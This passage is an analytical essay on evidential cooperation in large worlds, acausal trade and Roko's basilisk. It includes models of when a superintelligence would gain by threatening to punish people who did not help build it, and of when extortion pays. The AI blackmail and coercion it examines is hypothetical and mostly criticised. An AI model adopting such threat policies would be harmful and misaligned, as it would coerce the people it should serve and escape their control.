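MacAskill's measure of influentialness counts only what a unit of resources causes. Evidential and logical decision theorists have reason to count more than these causal effects. If the universe contains many people who reason as we do, our decision is evidence of what they decide, and all those decisions together may matter far more than anything we could cause alone. But the same would be true of decisions people make a century from now, so larger stakes don't settle whether to act now or wait.

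### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to give weight to distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents give weight to yours. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, using a game adapted from Hofstadter.

Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without talking to one another. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. D pays the sender more whatever the others do, yet everyone gets $38 if all reply C and only $5 if all reply D. Suppose the players are also told that Hofstadter picked them because they think alike about such puzzles. A player who settles on C should then expect more Cs from the others. On the evidential calculation, C is the better reply if choosing it raises each other player's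 chance of replying C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld thinks such games are rare on Earth, where other people are less like us and we usually have better evidence about what they will do. But the universe is probably far bigger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite. It will include agents we can never contact who are thinking about the same question in much the same way, though not all of them will want what we want.

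Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a happy society rich in art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art lives in a fascinating world full of suffering that she could easily relieve. Neither can affect the other's world. But if each promotes the other's values whenever the other would gain far more than she herself would lose, both end up much better off, and each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

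This argument works only for people who care what happens in places they will never see. It doesn't require them to repay anyone in particular. Oesterheld argues that we should help even agents who can't help us, because other agents, who could help us but whom we can't help, may face the same choice about us.

Nobody can exploit the correlation by making an exception for themselves. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate unless your name is Dennis" because he wants the most for himself, but another player, Dana, has the same reason to make an exception for Dana. If Dennis reasons this way, he should expect more defection from everyone.

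### When does compromise pay?

Suppose each of two agents can produce 10 units of value for its own goals, or 6 for its own and 6 for the other's. If both compromise they get 12 each, and if neither does they get 10 each. Let *p* be the chance that the other agent compromises if we do, and *q* the chance that it compromises if we don't. Compromising then gives us an expected 6 + 6*p* units and refusing gives us 10 + 6*q*, so we should compromise only if *p* − *q* is greater than two thirds. For example, we should compromise if doing so raises the other agent's chance of compromising from 10% to 80%, because we then expect 10.8 units instead of 10.6, but not if it raises that chance only to 70%, because we then expect 10.2.

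Few people would expect their own choice to be such strong evidence of a stranger's. Oesterheld answers that even a weak correlation matters when there are enough agents. Suppose 99.99% of agents have never thought about any of this and don't correlate with us at all. If the rest number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. Compared with that, the 4 units we give up matter very little.

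But some of those agents share our values, and whenever one of them compromises, our values lose another 4 units. Suppose a billion correlated agents share our values and a billion have the other agent's values. The table shows how much our values gain or lose if we compromise, depending on how much our choice raises each group's chance of compromising.

| Rise among agents who share our values | Rise among agents with the other values | Net effect on our values |
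|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.9 points | +14 million |
| 1 point | 0.1 points | −34 million |
| 1 point | none | −40 million |

Compromise is better when the second rise is more than two thirds of the first. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to a ratio. In a large universe, all our correlations can be weak without affecting this comparison, but it matters a great deal if they are much weaker with agents who want something else.

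### Bargaining without a meeting

Real agents would differ in their resources and opportunities as well as their values. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem among agents who are unsure what the others want and can do. He sorts agents into types, each with a belief about how common the other types are. A type gains from a compromise if the help it expects from other types exceeds what agents of its own type give up, with each weighted by how common those agents are. In the example above, if everyone compromises, we gain when more than 40% of the other agents have different values from ours, but if we are sure that they all share our values, we have nobody to trade with.

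The gains fall quickly when other types seem rare. Suppose two types have equal resources, and quadrupling spending on a goal doubles the good it does. The best compromise then looks like this.

| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Share of resources each gives to the other's values | Gain over going alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.62% |
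| 5% | 0.28% | 0.14% |

Once the chance is small, halving it cuts the gain to roughly a quarter. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease" because each side has less reason to give and expects less in return. If returns diminish faster than this, the gains shrink less.

Agents also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so if either person spends *x* units on them, that spending is worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. They could do better, because the first units Alice spends on Bob's goals are worth a lot to him, while the last units Bob spends on them are worth little.

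If each spends 1.25 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Bob still gets 3.16 and Alice gets 12.5. If each spends 2.5 on Bob's goals, Alice still gets 10 and Bob gets 4.47. Any amount in between makes both better off, so they need a way to choose one.

Oesterheld suggests that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities, with no extra weight for their own. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same sum to reach a result that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. But the weights are a problem, because multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 wouldn't change his preferences but would make the sum favour him heavily. Putting everyone's utilities on a common scale first, for example by giving them the same variance, can leave some agents worse off than if they had never compromised.

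Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Under it, Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, giving her 11.3 and him 3.84. Rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change this answer. A few plausible axioms support the solution, so agents who have never met might each work it out.

But the method needs a definition of what happens without a deal, and in ECL nobody negotiates. The natural choice is to assume that everyone pursues their own goals. If agents could instead pick a fallback that strengthens their position, such as a threat, some could end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. Subgroups may also do better by compromising only among themselves. Treutlein also shows that evidential reasoning doesn't determine a single bargain. Any outcome that everyone prefers to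 going alone can be an equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given what its choice implies about the others.

He sees no principled difference between ECL and acausal trade. In ECL, similarity between the agents replaces the detailed mutual prediction that acausal trade relies on. He thinks that people might manage ECL but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

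### Do we correlate with people who want other things?

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He therefore doubts that humans and early AIs should act on ECL, and thinks the same probably goes for advanced superintelligences. In the example with 10 and 6 units, he would put us in one of the table's lower rows, where compromise is the worse choice.

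Jim Buhler made a similar case in a 2023 essay, which he later posted with a warning that it might not reflect his current views. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only under demanding conditions. Both must accept compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. People don't even respond consistently to the same argument, since their mood and who presents it can affect their conclusions.

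Buhler thinks agents with linked decisions mostly owe the link to shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape their values. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. If a woman played a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, once against herself as she was before lunch and once against a random alien who also rejects causal decision theory, he would bet that her choice is linked to her earlier self's, not to the alien's. The few linked agents with other values would be such an unusual sample that we couldn't guess what they want. Someone who tried to help them would probably get nothing in return.

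For simplicity, Buhler treats correlation between agents as all or nothing, which excludes the many weak correlations that Oesterheld relies on. Including them wouldn't answer the objection, because their large number would multiply both the losses from agents who share our values and the gains from those who don't.

The better reply is that people with different values can reason about ECL in the same way. An evidential decision theorist can have almost any goals, as Oesterheld points out, and the argument for ECL is much the same whatever they are. Lukas Finnveden gives some evidence for this in *Implications of ECL*, observing that longtermists who mainly want to create a very good future have thought about ECL in similar ways to those who mainly want to prevent suffering. He also sees force in the opposing view that, because most of what we know about how people respond to such arguments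 comes from watching others, our own decision may be evidence mainly about agents who are especially like us, perhaps including in their values.

Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his own. He would therefore give those other values at least 10% of the weight he gives his own. At exactly 10%, he should help only when others gain more than ten times what his own values lose. He should therefore refuse the trade in the example, which gives others 6 units for every 4 given up, but the suffering reducer's hundredfold favour would qualify. In Treutlein's model, we can include doubts about correlation in the beliefs about how common each type is. With the diminishing returns assumed in the second table, a weight of 10% means giving away about 1% of one's resources, for a gain of about 0.5%.

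These are guesses, and it isn't clear that anybody could check them. An evidential theorist has to predict how others would act if she compromised and how they would act if she didn't. She will only do one or the other, so she can never test her prediction about the option she didn't take.

Suppose Ruth considers committing to a generous rule but decides against it because she predicts that Sam would exploit it. Sam had concluded that he would reciprocate. Both lose, and neither discovers the mistake, because Ruth never adopts the rule and her prediction is never tested. So two agents could become equally good at mathematics and at forecasting real events while still disagreeing about how their choices correlate.

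Treutlein describes a related circularity. To predict how a similar agent would respond, we have to consider how it is predicting our response, so we can't settle our beliefs before we choose.

Agents who regularly missed out on cooperation might face pressure to reason in more compatible ways. They could also occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, at the risk of disrupting cooperation that already works. Both remedies need feedback, which agents in separate parts of the universe never get.

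Some defenders of ECL think agents can avoid many of these difficulties by making a more abstract choice. Each could commit to doing its best for the combined values of everyone it cooperates with, instead of trying to match particular actions. Agents with completely different options might then face the same decision. This helps only if many kinds of agent would think of such a commitment and could keep it, and doubters think neither is obvious.

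### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that most of this is relevant even to an altruist who accepts causal decision theory, provided she has some doubt about the theory. Their argument, the Evidentialist's Wager, starts from a Newcomb problem with medicine instead of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and Box B holds ten doses if the predictor expected the chooser to take B alone.

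Taking both boxes saves one more life according to causal decision theory, but evidential decision theory says that taking only B saves nine more if the predictor is nearly perfect. If the chooser weighs each difference by how likely she thinks the theory is to be correct, she should take only B once she gives evidential decision theory more than a 10% chance.

Now suppose 999 people elsewhere face the same boxes and choose as she does. Her choice still has one life at stake on the causal theory, since she can't affect what the others do, but 9,000 on the evidential theory. A credence just over 0.01% in the evidential theory is therefore enough for her to take only B. The same reasoning applies to someone undecided between causal and functional decision theory.

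This calculation assumes that people should hedge between decision theories instead of following whichever one is correct. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with two cases. In the first, an opaque box holds a million cures if a predictor expected the chooser to take it alone, and a transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most of us would leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million cures, and the opaque box holds a million cures and the gum if the predictor expected the chooser to take it alone. Taking both now seems right. The evidential theorist takes one box in both cases and the causal theorist takes two, so neither theory alone explains why our intuitions switch. MacAskill and colleagues also ran a study and found that people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to evidential theory.

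In another of their cases, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 in which our descendants prove which decision theory is correct. Reading it costs $5. Someone about to choose between the boxes of medicine should surely pay. But if she should simply do whatever the correct theory requires, she shouldn't pay, because on either theory it would be better to make the right choice without reading the book and keep the $5.

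The wager also requires a common scale for comparing stakes across the two theories, and enough people who face similar choices and whose decisions correlate with one's own. MacAskill and colleagues propose a scale. They also note that an infinite universe would contain enough such people but would raise other problems.

Even if the wager shows that we should take evidential reasoning seriously, it doesn't show that we should compromise with distant agents. DiGiovanni's objection doesn't affect the medical example, because the correlated people there can all share the chooser's wish to save lives. But if we correlate only with agents who share our values, even an evidential theorist would choose 10 units for our own values over a compromise that gives 6 units to ours and 6 to those of other agents.

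### Does this favour acting now or later?

Suppose evidential decision theory is correct, and a million agents elsewhere match whatever we do. If a million will also match whatever our successors do, the choice between spending now and saving for later stays the same. A project worth 100 now and 150 later becomes worth 100 million now and 150 million later, so we should still wait. Distant correlations make the present more important than other times only if they increase the value of acting now more than the value of acting later.

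Finnveden thinks acausal considerations favour later actors, because they will know much more about which values exist elsewhere. They will also decide directly how to use the resources of space, which is when knowing what other civilisations want is most useful. Oesterheld similarly recommends ensuring that our descendants cooperate with distant agents, since they will be smarter and better at finding out how to help.

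ECL also slightly weakens one argument for the hinge claim, that humanity's extinction this century would be an enormous loss. If we care about what aliens value, the loss is smaller, because aliens may settle some of the space we would have settled. Finnveden estimates that only about a third of the space we could reach first is out of reach for everyone else. Intelligent life might also evolve again on Earth, and he supposes a one-in-three chance that it doesn't. Together, these figures imply that only about a tenth of the space would stay empty on average. Leaving aside extinction caused by AI, someone who went from ignoring alien values to valuing them as much as their own would therefore cut the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving alien values even half the weight of our own, so he expects the effect to be minor.

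The case for acting now is that people might make mistakes that nobody could undo. They might bind themselves rashly because they think they are in a commitment race, in which each agent tries to commit before the others. They might also learn too much too soon.

Knowledge could do harm because, as Oesterheld puts it, "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He imagines a player in the game with twenty letters who takes her reply to the post office, where a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own C is no longer evidence that others will choose C, so she changes it to D. The postal worker tells all the other players something similar, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. Each player can use the information, but they would all have done better without it.

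This seems to count against Finnveden's first reason for waiting, that later actors will know more. But learning what distant agents value still helps us choose what to offer. The problem comes from learning what they have decided, because our own choice can then give no evidence about their decisions. A superintelligence that investigated other civilisations in detail might learn both at once.

One remedy is updatelessness, which means following the policy we would have committed to before receiving the information. A player who had committed in advance to replying C would ignore the postal worker, and could expect similar players to do the same. Some supporters of ECL therefore think we should make certain commitments early, while we still know little. But this is hard to reconcile with Finnveden's warning against rash commitments, because although an early commitment might preserve the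 correlation, we would be making it when we knew least about what we were promising.

### Trading for richer universes

Dai (2018) takes the same backward-looking reasoning further in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. Our universe has vast unused resources, but other universes might have immensely more. Dai suggests that a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, should have made a deal to give up influence in this universe in return for influence in much richer ones.

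Since we already know which universe we are in, we may see no reason to honour such a deal. Oesterheld discusses a similar case, counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses money, but someone who follows the policy they would have chosen beforehand still pays. Anyone who rejects that reasoning can also decline to give up influence here for the sake of richer universes.

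Dai thinks that richer universes may contain many simulations of ours, and that we might be able to leave some of them, for instance by exploiting a software or hardware flaw. Leaving might be worth far more than filling this universe with good lives.

How much more a richer universe matters than ours depends on how we average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it matters 1,000 times as much as ours, and a 10% chance that it matters the same. If we set the value of our universe at 1, the richer one is worth about 900 on average. If we instead set the value of the richer universe at 1, ours is worth about 0.1 on average, so the richer one counts only about ten times as much. Neither choice of unit is obviously right. The Evidentialist's Wager needs a common scale for a similar reason.

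Dai says we might achieve this value one day, and asks what people can do now to make that more likely. If he is right, we lose little by not pursuing such opportunities ourselves, and the worst outcome for our generation would be to leave behind a civilisation that cannot pursue them.

### Is any of the work urgent?

Finnveden would leave most questions about how humanity should use ECL until later, and he looks for things that can't wait. He thinks it is important for humanity to become a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, though people had reason to want that even without ECL.

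Other supporters see more urgency, because they want future AI systems to practise ECL and think the chance to ensure this may soon pass. People might lose control of an AI that has no interest in ECL. The people in charge of an obedient AI might forbid it to consider the subject. An AI that shares our values might still make serious errors when it first thinks about distant agents. Trying to prevent these outcomes might also be evidence that other civilisations are trying to, so these supporters see the attempt itself as a way of cooperating.

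Sceptics reply that decision theory has too many open problems for us to solve in time. Having an AI make enormous decisions using a theory that humans specified could be worse than doing nothing. They would rather make AI good at philosophy and let it solve decision theory before it decides whether to cooperate with anyone far away. Work on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could also take effort away from making AI safe. Finnveden accepts that it might be best to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent.

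Much of this dispute depends on whether capable minds tend to reach the same conclusions about decision theory. If they do, our successors will probably reach those conclusions whatever we do this decade, and we can leave the subject to them. Otherwise, the first powerful AIs might keep whatever decision theory they start with, and a mistake in it could last as long as any locked-in value.

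## Why would a superintelligence threaten people who lived before it?

If people today can shape the long-run future, a future mind might threaten them to get what it wants. The best-known argument for expecting this is Roko's basilisk, which Roko Mijic posted on LessWrong in July 2010, while he was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely reading it supposedly puts people in danger. Most commenters rejected it. Roko assumed that he and his readers lived at a hinge of history, and that assumption gives his imagined AI its motive for threatening them.

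### The altruist's burden

The day before, Roko had posted *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, which asks why people give so little to the charities that do the most good. He borrowed an idea from public choice theory, the economic study of politics. A small industry can often win a subsidy because each firm gains a lot, while each taxpayer loses too little to notice. A generous donor is in the opposite position. She takes money and time from a few people close to her, such as friends, children and potential partners, to help billions of others by a tiny amount each. The few have a reason to retaliate, and the billions ignore her. Roko called this the altruist's burden.

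Suppose a woman makes a $10,000 gift that costs ten of her relatives $1,000 each and brings a billion strangers a benefit worth one cent each. The gift does a thousand times as much good as harm, but every relative has a reason to complain, and no stranger gains enough to thank her.

Roko's evidence that people punish generous donors was weak. He reported that the partner of someone important in the movement to reduce existential risk wanted that person to do less of it, and that his own family and friends thought him weird. He also cited experiments in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries but not on necessities, and made women more helpful in public but not in private. The experiments suggest that people give partly to impress others, as Roko said, but they didn't test whether anyone punishes generous donors.

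Some commenters replied that donors can choose friends who admire giving, and that relatives resent anything that takes up a person's time, not just charity. Others thought that someone who gave 5% of their income to a conventional charity could do good and still live very well. Roko accepted this, but insisted that the amount best for the donor is still far below the amount best for the world.

### Roko's argument

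Roko's next post, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, briefly described an AI that might push donors in the other direction. Here is the argument with its assumptions spelled out.

1. Money that people give to reduce existential risk before superintelligence arrives does vastly more good than money they give afterwards.
2. A benevolent superintelligence would therefore want people to have given more.
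3. It would reason acausally, and so would take account of how people in its past respond to their predictions of it.
4. Some of those people know enough to make such predictions.
5. If it had a policy of punishing informed people who gave too little, they would give more, and the benefit would exceed the cost of the punishments.
6. It would therefore adopt the policy.

The claim about money is a strong form of the hinge of history claim. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website that has often criticised LessWrong, quotes the phrase "crunch time for the entire human species" and reports that the Singularity Institute used to claim to save eight lives per dollar. At that rate, a donor who could have given $20,000 but gave only $5,000 has failed to save 120,000 people. Once a superintelligent singleton controls the resources of the accessible universe, another $15,000 makes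 almost no difference. In MacAskill's terms, influentialness is extremely high just before superintelligence and falls sharply soon after, as in the Value Lock-In view.

Roko had in mind a benevolent AI that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal of doing what people would want if they knew more. According to RationalWiki, such an AI would want people to have hurried to build it, because more than 150,000 people die every day that it doesn't exist. The passage gives a different reason, which is that more donations would make superintelligence more likely to turn out well. The two reasons can conflict, since careful work on safety might delay the AI.

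An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish people for not giving money, because by the time it existed they would already have given or not, and no punishment could change that. Roko's argument therefore requires an AI that uses something like timeless or updateless decision theory. Suppose Alice lives before an AI called Bob but has somehow read his source code. She can see that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice is responding to what she knows now about a program that will run later, so nothing has to travel back in time. If Bob followed causal decision theory, she could see that too, and would know that he wouldn't punish her.

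Bob also has to ignore his knowledge that he exists. Once he exists, the chance that somebody builds him is 100%, and no earlier gift could raise it. He can see a benefit in the policy only if he judges it as he would have before learning that he exists. The same updateless reasoning leads someone to pay $100 after losing the coin toss in counterfactual mugging.

Roko's AI would punish only "potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all of their disposable income, since people can respond only to a policy they have thought about. Those who had ignored the subject could enjoy a world of plenty, while perhaps the less generous half of the people working on it suffered. The argument seemed dangerous to read because, according to Roko, anyone who donated more out of fear of punishment would give the AI even more reason to threaten them.

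The punishment also has to matter to the donor. An AI built within a few decades could punish people who were still alive. It might punish simulations of those who had died, but RationalWiki points out that this would deter only people who regard a copy's suffering as their own. And the information needed to make an accurate copy may no longer exist.

The altruist's burden explains why an AI might think threats are necessary. A donor's relatives can punish her for giving, but the billion strangers who would each gain a cent have no way to punish her for not giving. An AI acting for all of them could impose a penalty large enough to outweigh anything her family might do.

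### The quantum billionaire trick

Roko's proposed escape relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He suggested that a donor buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. She would win in at least one branch, where she could pay for a great deal of work on existential risk. In nearly all branches she would lose only the price of the ticket, so her family would have little to complain about. Roko thought this would meet the AI's demand. He also hoped to trade acausally with unfriendly AIs in other branches. RationalWiki reports that when a commenter asked if he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

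The lottery has to depend on a quantum event that hasn't happened yet. If earlier events have already settled the winning number, the donor may lose in practically every branch. She could avoid this by using a quantum random number generator to choose which draw to enter.

But the trick doesn't increase the average amount she gives. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning $100 million. Her average donation, with each branch weighted by its probability, is $1. She would give twice as much, on average, by donating the $2 directly. If the AI wanted $20,000 from her, it would accept the ticket instead only if it cared that she was generous in some branch, no matter how improbable that branch was. She could gamble the whole $20,000, but then her family would lose as much as if she had given it away.

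*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a later EA Forum post, makes the same distinction with a different example. Suppose faster AI research in the United States either raises the chance of catastrophe from 0 to 98% or lowers it from 98% to 0, and we think the two are equally likely. If we toss a coin to decide whether to speed up research, the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If we use a quantum coin, the average is still 49%, but we are sure to make the safe choice in one branch. This is better only for someone with a special reason to want at least one branch to survive.

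### What Roko wanted people to do

Roko thought people should build a different AI instead of helping to build this one. In the comments, he called for a design that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work to reduce existential risk. Another commenter said that threats of torture would be more likely to bring an angry mob to the institute's gates than to raise money for it. Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

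He argued that we shouldn't build an AI to carry out our extrapolated wishes if it would torture the people who tried hardest to help. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI wouldn't do this, because torture and blackmail go against what people value. Both considered the punishment unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's proposed goal would lead to it.

Roko's AI was supposed to serve humanity, and he said only that it "may have precommitted" to punish people. A few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas and put the probability of harm at something like one in 500. Popular accounts, however, often turn his idea into an argument for helping the AI. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Roko asks what we should do if we are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming. If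 we help to create it, we guarantee our own obsolescence, but if we don't, it might punish us for eternity.

West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a July blog post, repeats a version of Roko's argument from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI promises not to torture a perfect copy of your mind for billions of years if you work to create it as fast as possible. This version replaces the AI's original demand, donations that reduce existential risk, with a demand for faster progress, and it leaves out Roko's conclusion. The post declines to discuss why an AI would bother when punishment can't affect the past. A causal decision theorist would also stop at that objection, but Roko's argument doesn't require any effect on the past because it depends on what people predict now.

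The basilisk is also often described as Pascal's wager with an AI in place of God. Pascal argued that we should live as believers because doing so requires only a finite sacrifice, while the reward or punishment may be infinite. Roko made the comparison in 2020, and the anthropologist Beth Singler examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. Both arguments weigh a sacrifice now against a terrible punishment later, although giving away all of one's disposable income is a much greater sacrifice than leading a Christian life. Pascal's God also doesn't need anything from the believer, and the wager is the same for rich and poor. Roko's AI punishes people to get something it wants, so it has much more reason to threaten a billionaire than someone with little money to give.

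Others had thought of such threats before Roko. According to RationalWiki, the researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote about acausal blackmail in March 2010, after Yudkowsky had described it at a workshop, and Roko's post mentioned someone at the institute who was already having nightmares about an AI that punished donors.

### How influence creates a motive

We can use a simple model to see how the AI's motive depends on the donor's influence. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured any of the quantities in it. Let *V* be what the AI gains if a person complies, *c* the cost of punishing a person who refuses, and *p* the chance that the threat makes the person comply. The policy pays if

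*pV* > (1 − *p*)*c*,

or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c*/(*V* + *c*). The table sets the cost of punishing at 1.

| Value of compliance | Chance of compliance above which the threat pays |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Suppose a gift made before superintelligence raises the chance of a good future by one in a billion, and that the AI values such a future a trillion times as much as it minds punishing one person. Compliance is then worth 1,000 times what the AI loses by punishing someone, so it gains from the threat even if only one person in 900 gives in. After superintelligence, the same gift might be worth only a thousandth of that loss, and the AI would gain from a threat only if it were almost certain of compliance. The hinge premise therefore gives the AI a reason to threaten people alive now but not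 people who live later.

But influence alone gives the AI no reason to threaten anyone. If a person is certain to refuse, *p* is 0 and the AI loses *c* however large *V* is. The same is true if she has never thought about the AI, since a threat she doesn't know about can't change what she does. An influential politician who has never heard of the AI is therefore a worse target than a student with a little money who worries about it constantly. Whether the AI has reason to threaten people thus depends largely on whether they can reliably refuse.

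*p* is easy to overestimate because some people would have given anyway. Suppose that 30 of 100 potential donors would give without any threat, and that the threat persuades one more. The AI gains one donor and has to punish 69 people, so it must value gaining a donor more than 69 times as much as avoiding a punishment. If we mistakenly credited the threat with all 31 donors, we would think 2.2 times was enough.

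A benevolent AI would also weigh the suffering it inflicts against the benefits of the threat. If punishing someone uses 1 unit of resources and does harm that the AI counts as 500 units, then *c* is 501. With compliance valued at 1,000, the threat is worth making only if the chance of compliance is above 33%, rather than 0.1%. The more the AI cares about the people it threatens, the less reason it has to threaten them. Roko called the punishment "oh-so-very utilitarian", which assumes that the benefits outweigh the harm.

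The model so far also assumes that people can do nothing worse than refuse, but the commenter who predicted an angry mob thought they might fight back. Suppose that of 100 people who hear of the threat, one complies and gives the AI 1,000 units, while two are appalled and work against it, setting it back 1,000 units each. The AI is 1,000 units worse off even before it punishes anybody. If everyone were ten times as influential, it would be 10,000 units worse off, so more influence makes a threat more attractive only if the threat produces more help than opposition.

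### Indifferent and hostile AIs

The same model applies to an AI that doesn't care about people. A paperclip-maker would lose less by punishing people than a benevolent AI would, because it wouldn't mind their suffering. It might gain an enormous number of paperclips from being built, so it too would value the help of people who live just before superintelligence. But it would want them to build a paperclip-maker, and work on AI safety would make that less likely.

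An acausal threat doesn't have to involve influence over the future. RationalWiki quotes an example by LessWrong contributor Mitchell Porter, in which an AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a New Yorker called Tom Carmody buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert and Tom live in universes that can't interact, but Tom happens to imagine Egbert, and Egbert happens to simulate someone like Tom. The example works only because Porter stipulates that Egbert is obsessed with what Tom buys. If Tom could decide which superintelligence gets built, many possible AIs would have a reason to be interested in him.

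A hostile AI might harm people whatever they did. RationalWiki mentions AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which blames humanity for its tormented existence, kills everyone but five people and tortures the survivors. If an AI like AM would punish the people who helped to create it, the best response is not to help. If it would torture everyone regardless, it isn't making a threat, because nobody can avoid the harm by complying. To make a threat, it would have to spare people who did what it wanted, and they would have to be able to predict this.

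A hostile AI that expected safety researchers to prevent its creation might have reason to adopt a policy of punishing those who kept working. An influential researcher might then face threats from a benevolent AI that punishes her for doing too little and a hostile one that punishes her for doing anything, and she couldn't satisfy both.

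## Would such a threat work against an agent that reasons well?

A threat is worth making only if its target is likely enough to give in. An agent that reasons well might make sure that it is never likely enough to do so. It is hard to say whether that is possible even in ordinary extortion, where the two sides can talk.

### Alice's button

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, describes a case in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

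| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob looks only at these figures, he should pay when he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. If Alice is bound to carry out her threat, she gains by making it when the chance that he pays is above one third. But if nothing binds her, she has no reason to press the button once he has refused, because that would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. Bob can see this, so Alice has to convince him that she would press it anyway. She might do this by destroying a little of his money first, or by having a reputation for ruthlessness to protect.

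Bob can make the threat less attractive. Suppose he has his own button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat now costs Alice $2,500, so it is worth making only if there is at least a 71% chance that he will pay. If three other people would see Bob pay and then extort $1,000 each from him, giving in would cost him $4,000 in total, and he should pay only if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Alice will press her button.

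### Why would the AI punish anyone?

Commenters on LessWrong objected in 2010 that Roko's AI would see punishment as a waste of resources, since the punishment would come too late to bring in any money. Alice might press her button to frighten her next victim, but a superintelligence with no rivals and no further need for donations would not have that reason to punish anyone.

The objection holds for an AI that follows causal decision theory or the usual form of evidential decision theory. The evidential AI would already know what each donor gave, so its decision to punish would give it no new evidence about the donors' decisions. Only an updateless AI, which sets that knowledge aside when it chooses a policy, might still punish them. So for Roko's threat to work, the AI has to do more than reject causal decision theory.

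### Being believed is cheaper than punishing

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that even an updateless AI would prefer people to believe in the threat without it having to punish anyone. Suppose the AI gains 1,000 units of utility when a person complies and loses 1 when it punishes someone. If 1% of the people who have heard of the threat comply because they imagine it, the AI gains an average of 10 per person. Punishing the other 99% would reduce that gain by 0.99 per person, so the AI does better to let people imagine the punishment and punish nobody.

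Punishing people makes sense for the AI only if they could tell whether it really would. In this example, a policy of really punishing has to raise the share of people who comply by at least 0.1 percentage points over a policy of leaving them to imagine the punishment. But people get their ideas about the AI from blog posts and novels written before it existed, and those ideas would be the same under either policy. In the standard illustration of Roko's argument, by contrast, the person threatened has read the AI's source code. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

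The basilisk's threat depends on the person understanding the superintelligence, and a superintelligence's skill at predicting people does nothing to help them predict it. Someone who worries about the basilisk might reply that rough knowledge is enough, because one-boxing in Newcomb's problem pays off when the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time, and 0.1 percentage points is a small requirement. But that requirement applies to how well the predictor understands the person.

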